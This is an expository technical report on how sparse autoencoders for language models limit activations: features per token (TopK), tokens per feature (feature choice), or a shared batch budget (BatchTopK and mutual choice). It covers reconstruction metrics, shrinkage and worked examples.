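# Limiting features per token or tokens per feature in sparse autoencoders

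## Sparse autoencoders and the measures used to judge them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger network as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its output, train sparse autoencoders mostly on language models. The method depends on most features being inactive most of the time, so every design limits how often features activate. A designer can cap the number of features that activate on each token (a short piece of text), the number of tokens that activate each feature, or only the total number of activations. The choice affects how many features go unused, how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the original activity, and possibly how easily people can interpret the features.

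### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, that vector has 768 entries. Work on sparse autoencoders often uses "token" to mean the vector rather than the piece of text, and this report does the same.

Looking at what makes each neuron fire mostly fails to show what a model has detected in a text, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

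The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more things than it has dimensions by using a direction in activation space (a particular mix of neurons) for each one, with the directions overlapping slightly. The overlap does limited harm as long as few of these things are present at once. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons appear even though the network has enough neurons to represent each thing separately.

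A toy calculation by Bricken and colleagues makes that less surprising. Their model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on two features. The group had tried to build language models without superposition and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. Partly for this reason, they turned to decomposing activations after training.

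For GPT-2 small, researchers usually attach their autoencoders to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The computation there does not treat the 768 axes differently from other directions, so there is little reason to expect any one entry to have a meaning of its own.

### Encoder, sparsifying step and decoder

A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful directions instead of meaningful neurons. It has one hidden layer, much wider than its input, and each unit of that layer is a feature with its own direction in activation space. One of the sizes that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on GPT-2 small has 6,144 features, eight for every dimension of the input. With $x$ for the 768-entry activation vector, the computation runs in three steps:

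$$z' = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

$$z = \sigma(z')$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has 6,144 rows and 768 columns, and it turns the input into 6,144 scores, one per feature. These are the pre-activations $z'$. The sparsifying step $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, which leaves the feature activations $z$. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has 768 rows and 6,144 columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. If 32 features are active, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus 32 of those columns, each multiplied by its activation. The other 6,112 features contribute nothing. (Some versions, including the one by Bussmann and colleagues, leave out the subtraction of $b_{\text{dec}}$ in the first step.)

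With 6,144 unknowns and only 768 equations, infinitely many combinations of features would reproduce $x$ equally well. Requiring that only a few features be active narrows these down and makes the problem solvable. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, meaning intractable in general, so the encoder uses a quick approximation, a single matrix multiplication followed by $\sigma$. Bricken and colleagues preferred this to stronger algorithms partly because a stronger one might find features that the language model itself cannot use.

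For example, one of their features responded mainly to text in Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

Designs differ mainly in the activation function $\sigma$. The original design used ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Later designs keep only the highest scores for each token, for each feature or across a whole batch.

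### The ReLU design and its L1 penalty

ReLU alone does not produce much sparsity, since any positive score survives it. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained their autoencoder on a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the designer has to tune. The L1 penalty is a substitute for the number of active features, known as L0, which is the quantity the designer wants to limit. Training cannot use L0 directly because it does not change when an activation moves slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

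An autoencoder could reduce its penalty without becoming any sparser by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder column to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Fixing each decoder column at length 1 prevents this.

It does not remove a second defect, which researchers call shrinkage. Suppose a single feature points exactly along the input and its correct activation is $a$. If the autoencoder gives it activation $f$, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest when $f$ is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which $a$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, so the autoencoder reconstructs ½ instead of 1. The feature is active either way, so the lower value does not make the representation sparser. In this simple case, every activation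 above $\lambda/2$ is reduced by the same amount, so weak activations lose a larger share of their value than strong ones.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoder features, provides direct evidence that this happens in trained autoencoders. The audit froze the set of features that each autoencoder had selected and re-optimised only their activation values. In the L1 autoencoder, the values rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. In an autoencoder that kept a fixed number of features and had no L1 penalty, the average value did not change.

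It is less clear whether correcting the values is enough. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that the penalty can also worsen the autoencoder's feature directions, and found that rescaling the activations afterwards did not fully repair the damage. Both results can hold, because the audit's procedure could set a new value for every active feature on every token, which allows more correction than rescaling does. Either way, a comparison against an L1 autoencoder partly measures shrinkage, and a new selection rule can beat that baseline just by dropping the penalty.

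### Measuring reconstruction

The simplest measure of quality is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$ over many tokens. It depends on the scale of the activations and on how researchers prepare them, so raw values from different papers are hard to compare. For example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rescale every input vector to length 1 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.

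Normalised MSE deals with the problem of scale by dividing by the error of a trivial competitor that always predicts the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{normalised MSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the autoencoder does no better than the constant guess. At 0.2, the reconstruction misses a fifth of the variance in the activations. This ratio is also called the fraction of variance unexplained.

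Neither version takes account of which errors matter. An autoencoder can have a low MSE and still miss some small component of the activation on which the language model relies. Loss recovered tests for this by running the language model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and measuring its cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for poor next-token predictions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the formula

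$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\hat{x}} - CE_{x}}{CE_{0} - CE_{x}}$$

where $CE_{x}$ is the model's loss with its own activations, $CE_{\hat{x}}$ its loss with the reconstructions, and $CE_{0}$ its loss when zeros replace the activations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these losses are 3.0, 3.35 and 10.0. The autoencoder has then recovered 95% of the loss.

Even a poor reconstruction gets a high percentage of loss recovered, because zeroing the residual stream damages a language model so badly that the denominator is very large. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, with 16 million features trained on GPT-4, had a loss recovered of 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions only matched the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. They consider this comparison of computing budgets the more natural measure, though they also report the plain increase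 in cross-entropy, as Bussmann and colleagues do. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024), which introduced the rule of capping tokens per feature, uses a normalised loss recovered. A gap of a point or two on such a scale may reflect a sizeable difference in the model's predictions.

All of these measures mean little unless the autoencoders being compared are equally sparse, because more active features make reconstruction easier. Even at equal sparsity, a good score doesn't guarantee that the features are informative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token by having a separate feature for every possible vector, which would teach researchers nothing. Researchers therefore also score how interpretable the features are.

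### The batch as a table

Autoencoders train on batches of tokens. A batch can be pictured as a table with one row per token and one column per feature, where each cell holds the activation of that feature on that token. Nearly all cells are zero. Ayonrinde trains with batches of 1,536 tokens, so a table with 6,144 features would have about 9.4 million cells. If 32 features are active on the average token, 49,152 of those cells are non-zero, or roughly one in 190.

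L0 describes the rows. It is the number of active features on a token, and papers normally report its average over many tokens. Firing frequency, which Bricken and colleagues call feature density, describes the columns: it is the share of tokens on which a given feature is active. Both come from counting the same cells, so they are tied together. For a batch of $B$ tokens and $F$ features, with $n_i$ for the number of tokens on which feature $i$ fires,

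$$B \times \text{average } L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{F} n_i$$

In the example, 1,536 tokens with an average of 32 active features each give 49,152 activations, which is an average of 8 tokens for each of the 6,144 features. Average L0 therefore determines the average firing frequency (here 8 in 1,536, or 0.52%), but not how the activations are distributed among features or tokens.

The two tables below each have four tokens, four features and eight active cells, marked 1, so the average L0 is 2 in both. In the first, every token has exactly two active features, but some features are active on more tokens than others.

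| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| Token 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| Token 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **2** |
| Token 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **2** |
| Column total | **4** | **2** | **2** | **0** | **8** |

In the second, every feature fires on exactly two tokens, and it is the rows that are lopsided.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Row total |
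|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| Token 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Token 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Column total | **2** | **2** | **2** | **2** | **8** |

Trained autoencoders vary both in how many features are active on each token and in how many tokens activate each feature. When Bussmann and colleagues fixed only the total number of active features in each batch, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. Ayonrinde studied autoencoders published by Gao's group, which allow the same number of features on every token, and found that some features still fired much more often than others. Their firing frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, with a few features firing very often and many firing rarely.

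The dead features, whose columns stay empty, are at the end of that tail. An empty column in one batch doesn't show that a feature is dead, since a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 appears in only about one in 65 batches of this size. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead when it has not fired for 10 million tokens, a threshold that Ayonrinde also cites and credits to Bricken and colleagues. Barez and colleagues instead suggest a firing frequency below 0.01%, but say the threshold should vary with the setting.

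The choice of rule can completely change which features count as dead. In one autoencoder, Bricken and colleagues found two clusters of features, one with frequencies around 1 in 100,000 and one around 1 in 10 million. From informal inspection, they judged almost all features in the first cluster interpretable and almost none in the second. A cut-off of 0.01% would count both clusters as dead. The 10-million-token rule counts a feature as alive if it fires at least once in that span. This keeps the first cluster but also much of the second, since a feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 63% chance of meeting the rule. An autoencoder can therefore have few dead features by this measure and still have many that are not interpretable.

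## Choosing which features fire under a fixed budget

Suppose a sparse autoencoder with $F$ features can use at most $M$ activations on a batch of $B$ tokens. Ayonrinde treats choosing which token-feature pairs to activate as an allocation problem, where the goal is to minimize reconstruction error. This problem has no quick solution, because the value of activating one feature depends on which others are active. Ayonrinde therefore substitutes the easier problem of keeping the pairs with the highest pre-activations. Token choice, feature choice and mutual choice all solve this easier problem under different restrictions.

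### The mask and its constraints

Let $z'_{ij}$ be the pre-activation, or score, of feature $j$ on token $i$. A mask $S$ is a table of the same size with a 1 in each cell that stays active and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the two tables cell by cell gives the feature activations. The easier problem is then

$$\max_{S}\ \sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{F} S_{ij}\,z'_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\quad S_{ij}\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\le M$$

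Mutual choice selects the $M$ highest scores in the table, regardless of row or column. Barez and colleagues write BatchTopK as the same maximisation with $M = kB$, so the two methods use the same selection rule.

Token choice adds a constraint on the rows:

$$\sum_{j}S_{ij}=k\ \text{ for every token } i,\qquad M=kB$$

Feature choice adds one on the columns:

$$\sum_{i}S_{ij}=m\ \text{ for every feature } j,\qquad M=mF$$

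The designs are equally sparse on average when $kB = mF$. In the batch described earlier, an average of 32 features per token therefore means a quota of 8 tokens per feature. Each feature $j$ can instead have its own quota $m_j$, provided that the quotas add up to $M$. Ayonrinde's main version uses unequal quotas.

Mutual choice allows every mask that satisfies a row or column constraint, so adding either constraint can lower the total score that the mask keeps but cannot raise it.

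### A worked example with six activations

Take three tokens, six features and a budget of $M = 6$, with these invented scores:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Token 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Token 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

There are 18,564 ways to place six activations in this table, but each rule finds its best mask just by sorting.

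| Rule | Token 1 keeps | Token 2 keeps | Token 3 keeps | Total kept | Silent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token choice, $k=2$ | A, B | A, B | A, C | 33.2 | D, E, F |
| Feature choice, $m=1$ | A, B, C, D | E | F | 30.2 | none |
| Mutual choice | A, B, C | A, B | A | 39 | D, E, F |

Token choice keeps a score of 1.2 on token 3, because each token must have two active features, and discards a 7 on token 1. Feature choice uses every feature but loses more total score. Features A and B can each fire on only one token, and token 1 scores higher on both, so token 2 loses its scores of 6 and 5. Token 2 keeps only a 2.5 on feature E, and feature F fires on token 3 with a score of just 0.7.

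The total is low because the quotas are equal. If A could instead fire on three tokens, B on two, C on one and the other features on none, feature choice would keep activations of 9, 6 and 4 on A, 8 and 5 on B, and 7 on C. Mutual choice produces the same mask, with a total of 39 and three silent features. Token choice would also produce it if the three tokens had budgets of 3, 2 and 1.

Feature choice matches mutual choice on a given batch whenever its quotas equal the column totals of the mutual-choice mask. A designer doesn't know those totals in advance, and they change from batch to batch, so fixed quotas can at best match them on average.

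### Each rule as a threshold

Keeping the highest scores in a group is the same as keeping every score above some cut-off. To derive this for feature choice, attach a price $\tau_j$ to each activation of feature $j$ and subtract the cost of departing from the quota:

$$\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}z'_{ij}-\sum_j\tau_j\Big(\sum_i S_{ij}-m_j\Big)=\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\,(z'_{ij}-\tau_j)+\sum_j\tau_j m_j$$

The last term does not depend on the mask. The rest is largest when $S_{ij}$ is 1 for cells with scores above $\tau_j$ and 0 for cells with scores below it. Ignoring ties, the column total meets the quota when $\tau_j$ lies between the lowest score that fits the quota and the next one down.

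Feature choice therefore has one cut-off per feature. The same steps give token choice one cut-off per token and mutual choice one cut-off for the whole table. In the example, the feature-choice cut-off must be between 6 and 9 for feature A but between 0.5 and 0.7 for feature F. The token-choice cut-off must be between 7 and 8 for token 1 and between 0.9 and 1.2 for token 3. The mutual-choice cut-off can be any value between 3 and 4.

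The cut-offs for token choice depend only on the token itself, so a token activates the same features whether it is processed alone or with a thousand others. The other two rules make tokens compete. Suppose a new token that scores 10 on A and B, and little on anything else, replaces token 3. Token 1 then loses both A and B under feature choice, and token 2 loses B under mutual choice, although their own scores have not changed. A researcher studying which features a piece of text activates would therefore get results that depend on the other text in the batch.

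Designers solve this by fixing the cut-off after training. For BatchTopK, Bussmann and colleagues take the lowest positive activation in each of several batches and use the average as a single threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on features that last over several tokens, estimates its threshold during training and describes such a rule as equivalent to the original selection. The equivalence is approximate, since a fixed threshold lets through more than $M$ activations in a batch with unusually high scores and fewer in a batch with low ones.

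For processing single tokens or sequences, Ayonrinde also suggests a fixed threshold, but doesn't work out the details for feature choice. The derivation above implies that feature choice would need one threshold per feature. Its encoder would then have the same form as JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero if it falls below that feature's threshold. JumpReLU learns its thresholds under a penalty on the number of active features, which doesn't fix how often each feature fires, whereas feature choice fixes those frequencies, and they determine the thresholds.

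### The budgets as assumptions about the data

Setting a budget also means assuming how many features each activation vector contains. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) makes this precise by treating the training objective as Bayesian inference. The squared reconstruction error corresponds to the likelihood, and the sparsity rule corresponds to the prior, the probability distribution assumed for feature activations before any data are observed.

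Under the prior for TopK, every token has exactly $K$ active features, and all sets of $K$ features are equally likely. Under the prior for BatchTopK, each token's number of active features is drawn from a common distribution with mean $K$, and all sets of that size are again equally likely.

TopK enforces one part of these priors, the number of active features, on every token. The other part, that all sets of features are equally likely, only means that the rule has no preference among features. Trained TopK autoencoders can still use some features far more than others, and the Zipf-like feature frequencies in the autoencoders from Gao's group show that they do.

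Lubana and colleagues' method extends to feature choice, though they do not analyse it. A separate constraint for each column gives each feature its own multiplier, and under the resulting prior, feature $j$ fires independently on each token with probability $m_j/B$. With the equal quota of 8 tokens per feature, the number of active features on a token would have a standard deviation of about 5.6 around its mean of 32. On this reading, feature choice amounts to assuming in advance how common each feature is, while letting the number of active features per token vary. This is an inference from the form of the constraint, and nobody has tested whether it describes trained feature-choice autoencoders.

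The TopK and BatchTopK priors, like feature choice, also assume that tokens are independent of each other and that the number of active features has the same distribution at every position in a text. Lubana and colleagues present evidence against this from two language models. The intrinsic dimension of the activations, a rough measure of how many concepts are needed to describe them, rises steadily with position in the text. The preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation vector.

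TopK is the least able to adapt to this, because it gives the tenth token of a document as many features as the thousandth. BatchTopK can give later tokens more, though its prior does not favour this. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the budget is smaller than the local dimension of the data, an autoencoder with low error must switch between different sets of features for nearly identical inputs.

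Feature choice has a different problem when the tokens in a batch are related. If a batch came from one long Arabic document, a feature for Arabic script might be relevant to hundreds of tokens, but its quota would let it fire on only a few. Ayonrinde shuffles the activations before training, which spreads such tokens over many batches. The problem could return when a researcher applies the quotas to a single document. Using fixed thresholds instead would avoid it.

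### Why keep the highest scores?

All three rules replace reconstruction error with the total score, which makes sense only if larger activations contribute more to the reconstruction. Ayonrinde calls this assumption the Monotonic Importance Heuristic and gives an informal argument for it. Each decoder direction has length 1, so a feature with activation $\varepsilon$ adds a vector of length $\varepsilon$ to the reconstruction. Only a few features are active in a space of hundreds of dimensions, so their vectors probably cancel each other little. If so, a feature with a small activation cannot affect the error much.

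The size of the effect follows from expanding the square. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the current error and $d$ the feature's direction, removing the feature changes the squared error by

$$\lVert e+\varepsilon d\rVert^2-\lVert e\rVert^2=2\varepsilon\,(e\cdot d)+\varepsilon^2$$

which is at most $2\varepsilon\lVert e\rVert+\varepsilon^2$ in size. Ayonrinde gives the limit as $\varepsilon\lVert e\rVert$, which is too low, but the argument needs only that the limit shrinks with $\varepsilon$. It does not show that a large activation has a large effect, only that it can have one.

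If the decoder directions were all at right angles, the heuristic of keeping the largest activations would minimise the squared error, because the error from dropping a set of features would be the sum of their squared activations. In the worked example, if all 18 scores are taken as correct activations, mutual choice would miss 9% of the total squared activation, token choice 25% and feature choice 30%. Squaring gives large scores more weight than they have in the plain totals of 39, 33.2 and 30.2.

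A dictionary with more features than dimensions cannot have all its directions at right angles. How much overlap the rule tolerates is the subject of a theorem by Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper that introduced the TopK rule. They suppose that the input is an exact combination of $k$ features with activations $z_1 \ge \dots \ge z_k > 0$, and that the encoder scores each feature by the inner product of its decoder direction with the input. Let $\mu$ be the largest inner product, in absolute value, between any two directions. Overlap can lower the score of a feature that is present to no less than $z_k - k\mu z_1$, and raise the score of an absent one to no more than $k\mu z_1$. Keeping the $k$ highest scores therefore finds the right features whenever

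$$k\mu\le\frac{z_k}{2z_1}$$

*Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) gives the condition for equally strong features as $\mu \le 1/(2k)$. With 32 active features, no two directions could overlap by more than 1/64, or about 0.016. If the strongest activation is ten times the weakest, the limit falls to 0.0016.

An autoencoder of the size used for GPT-2 small cannot meet either limit. By the Welch bound, a standard result in geometry, any 6,144 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.034. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the highest scores belong to the right features, but the selection may still work in practice. The theorem covers the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up in the wrong direction, and it assumes an encoder that reuses the decoder's directions. A separately trained encoder may compensate for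 some of the overlap.

Selecting the features with the highest scores can pick an absent feature over a present one. Suppose an input consists of feature P with activation 10 and feature Q, at right angles to it, with activation 1. A feature R is absent but overlaps with P by 0.3 and with Q not at all. The scores are 10 for P, 3 for R and 1 for Q, so a rule that keeps the two highest-scoring features picks P and R and misses Q.

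Orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower algorithm, would get this right. It picks the feature with the highest score, subtracts that feature's contribution from the input and scores the features again on what is left, so R's score drops to zero once P's contribution is removed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a classical condition under which this algorithm finds all $k$ features in $k$ steps. The condition limits only the overlaps between directions and does not depend on the ratio of the weakest to the strongest activation, which makes Makhzani and Frey's condition so strict.

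Ayonrinde names two other weaknesses of the heuristic. Features may differ in natural scale, so a score of 2 could be high for one feature and low for another. Some small activations may also be critical in a particular context, for the reconstruction or for the language model's predictions.

Feature choice is less sensitive to differences in scale between features because it compares scores only within a column. If all of feature F's scores in the example are multiplied by 8, the feature-choice mask stays the same. Under token choice, however, F replaces C on token 3, and under mutual choice it replaces A on the same token. JumpReLU has a similar advantage to feature choice because each feature has its own threshold. But when decoder directions have length 1, a feature with low scores contributes little to the reconstruction, so keeping it active makes sense only if it matters for another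 reason, such as its effect on the model's predictions.

The evidence for the heuristic is indirect. Ayonrinde notes that Gated autoencoders, which separate the decision to activate a feature from the size of its activation, tend to perform better when the two computations share weights. Sharing ties a feature's selection to its size, so the result may support the heuristic. Ayonrinde also acknowledges that such a built-in assumption may help smaller autoencoders and become unnecessary in larger ones.

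### The parallel with mixture-of-experts models

The names "token choice" and "feature choice" come from research on mixture-of-experts models. These are language models in which some layers consist of many separate sub-networks, called experts. A component called the router scores every token-expert pair and sends each token to only a few experts, which saves computation. In token-choice routing, each token goes to its $k$ highest-scoring experts. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, reversed this and let each expert take the tokens that score highest for it. With $n$ tokens, $e$ experts and an average of $c$ experts per token, each expert takes

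$$k=\frac{n\,c}{e}$$

tokens. This is the equal quota of feature choice, $m = kB/F$, in other letters.

One complaint about token-choice routing is that some experts receive too many tokens while others get too little training. Another is that every token gets the same amount of computation, whether it needs it or not. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, credits expert choice with solving both problems. Both have direct counterparts in sparse autoencoders.

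In a model with 8 billion active parameters and 64 experts, expert choice reached the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error) in less than half as many training steps as token choice with two experts per token. After fine-tuning on 11 language tasks, it averaged 92.6, compared with 90.3 for token choice.

To separate the effect of balancing load across experts from that of varying the number of experts per token, Zhou and colleagues capped expert choice at two experts per token. Since the average was also two, every token had exactly two experts and every expert had the same number of tokens, which satisfied a row and a column constraint at once. In a smaller model with 64 experts, the cap lowered fine-tuning accuracy from 84.0 to 83.2, barely above the 83.0 of token choice. Perplexity also got worse, but remained clearly better than with token choice. Assigning tokens to experts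 by a fixed formula, which also balances the load, gave an accuracy of 81.3.

Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from letting the number of experts vary between tokens. Mutual choice likewise lets the number of features vary between tokens in a sparse autoencoder, without any quotas. The perplexity result is better evidence that balance itself helps. In the worked example, imposing both constraints, with one token per feature and two features per token, would reduce the total score to 24.8, the lowest of all.

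The analogy is weaker when it comes to the purpose of quotas. An overloaded expert slows down the whole model, and tokens beyond its capacity go unprocessed. Zhou and colleagues found that, under token choice, some experts exceeded their capacity by 20–40%. A feature that fires on many tokens causes neither problem. Experts can also divide the work in whatever way keeps them equally busy, but researchers want each feature to correspond to something in the text, and some of those things, such as Arabic script, are rarer than others. An equal quota may therefore be a poor fit for thousands of features even if it works for 64 experts.

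## Fixing the number of features per token, and sharing the budget across a batch

Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK rule in 2013, before sparse autoencoders were applied to language models. They used it on images, mainly handwritten digits and photographs of toys, and classified the images using the resulting features. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI later used the rule in sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and GPT-4.

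### Training with TopK

TopK uses the encoder and decoder described earlier. On each token, it keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction. Makhzani and Frey's encoder reused the decoder's directions, as their theorem assumes. Gao and colleagues instead train a separate encoder matrix. Their code also sets negative scores to zero, but this makes no visible difference to training because the $k$ highest scores are almost always positive.

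Each token trains only the features that it keeps. Write $A$ for the set of kept features, $d_j$ for the direction of feature $j$, and $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the input that the reconstruction misses. The gradient of the squared error is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} -2\,(e\cdot d_j) & \text{if } j \in A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training raises a kept feature's activation on this token if the feature points towards the missing part of the input, $e$, and lowers it if the feature points the other way. It also turns the feature's direction slightly towards $e$. A feature that narrowly missed selection gets no gradient from the token, even if it would have reduced the error more than one of the selected features. The selection itself has no gradient, because a tiny change in the scores normally leaves the same $k$ features on top.

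With $k = 32$ and 6,144 features, each token trains about one feature in 190. Features that rarely score high therefore rarely learn, and some die, so Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss for dead features. Makhzani and Frey had the same problem at low $k$. They started with $k = 100$, so that every feature got some training, and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of the run.

TopK needs no L1 penalty because the selection already limits the number of active features. In the earlier example of a single feature with correct activation $a$, the loss is now just $(a - f)^2$, which is smallest when $f = a$, so the activation doesn't shrink. The designer can also set the sparsity directly, instead of training several autoencoders to find the right penalty coefficient. Fixing the length of the decoder columns still makes sense, but now because of the selection step. Otherwise, doubling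 a feature's scores and halving the length of its decoder column would leave its contribution unchanged but make it more likely to be in the top $k$.

Gao and colleagues repeated the earlier audit's test for shrinkage and also found shrinkage in ReLU autoencoders, but not in TopK ones. In their case, correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two designs, so TopK must also select better features or learn better directions.

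### What a fixed number of features costs

Language models often receive a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of each text. Nothing comes before it, so its activation vector is always the same, and an autoencoder could in principle represent it with a single feature. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 32$ still activates 32 features on it. On a token with 40 relevant features, the same autoencoder has to leave out eight.

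The surplus features on the BOS token also complicate interpretation. The token's vector never changes, so a trained autoencoder activates the same 32 features on it each time. If every text is 128 tokens long, each of those features fires on at least 0.78% of tokens, above the average of 0.52% for a dictionary of 6,144 features. A researcher who looks up where one of them fires would repeatedly find the BOS token, whatever else the feature responds to.

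The waste on this one token is small, however. Reducing it from 32 features to one would free 31 activations per text, or about a quarter of a feature for each of the other 127 tokens. Most of any sizeable improvement from a flexible budget must therefore come from differences among ordinary tokens. Gao and colleagues call the fixed number "likely suboptimal" and say the ideal would be to constrain only the average.

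### Why TopK autoencoders fit their training value of k

A researcher might want to change $k$, the number of features per token, after training an autoencoder. Gao and colleagues tested this. Reconstruction got gradually worse as they lowered $k$ below its training value. It improved a little when they raised $k$ slightly, but became substantially worse when they raised it a lot. The effect on the language model's predictions was milder. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to $k$.

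This is probably because the gradient never corrects a feature's score on tokens where the feature misses the cut, so scores below the cut can take values that would damage the reconstruction. In the earlier example with overlapping features, the input consists of feature P with activation 10 and feature Q with activation 1, while feature R is absent but scores 3 because it overlaps with P. With $k = 1$, the autoencoder keeps only P, the squared error is 1, and nothing in training pushes R's score on this token towards zero. Raising $k$ to 2 adds three units of R, which the input does not contain, and the squared error rises to 10. Raising $k$ to 3 adds Q as well, but the error only falls to 9.

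Multi-TopK, a variant that Gao and colleagues designed to correct this, adds up the reconstruction errors for two or more values of $k$. One version that worked was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

With $k = 32$, each training step reconstructs the token once from its 32 highest-scoring features and once from its 128 highest, and the second error counts for an eighth as much. The features ranked 33rd to 128th therefore also receive a gradient. In the example, the second term would lower R's score. Gao and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained this way has a progressive code, meaning that adding features in order of activation kept improving the reconstruction for every number of features they tried. The error at the original $k$ was slightly larger than without the second term.

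### Selecting over the whole batch

BatchTopK differs from TopK only in how it selects features. Bussmann and colleagues train with batches of 4,096 tokens, so a dictionary of 12,288 features produces about 50 million scores per batch. With $k = 32$, BatchTopK keeps the 131,072 highest scores in the batch, however they are distributed among tokens. A token can end up with none. The gradient works as in TopK, except that whether a token contributes to a feature's gradient depends partly on the other tokens in the batch.

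Ayonrinde developed Mutual Choice at about the same time, with the same selection rule but smaller batches and an additional auxiliary loss for features that fire too rarely. Both autoencoders varied the number of active features per token. In Bussmann and colleagues' autoencoder, the number ranged from one to more than 80, and the BOS token produced a separate peak at the low end. Ayonrinde also found two peaks, the lower one from the BOS token, but in that autoencoder the BOS token used about 10 features.

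Ayonrinde points out that one feature ought to be enough to represent the BOS vector. The selection rule does little to encourage this, because it keeps every score above the cut-off rather than finding the smallest sufficient set of features. If ten features point partly along the BOS vector and score highly, all ten stay active. Merging them into one would free nine activations for other tokens, but the gradient does not pass through the selection, so it doesn't reflect this benefit.

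The rule gives more features to tokens with more high scores, which both papers describe as giving more features to more difficult or complex tokens. But doubling the length of an activation vector roughly doubles its scores, so more of them pass the cut-off even though the token is no harder to reconstruct. Ayonrinde avoids this particular distortion by rescaling every input to length 1. Still, the only concrete example in either paper of the number of features matching a token's difficulty is the BOS token, which is the easiest token of all and so provides little evidence about the others.

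When a batch shares its budget, the same token can get 25 features in one batch and 35 in another, depending on the other tokens, so training covers a range of values of $k$ without an extra loss term. Ayonrinde reports that Mutual Choice autoencoders have a progressive code over a wider range than TopK autoencoders, but gives no figures.

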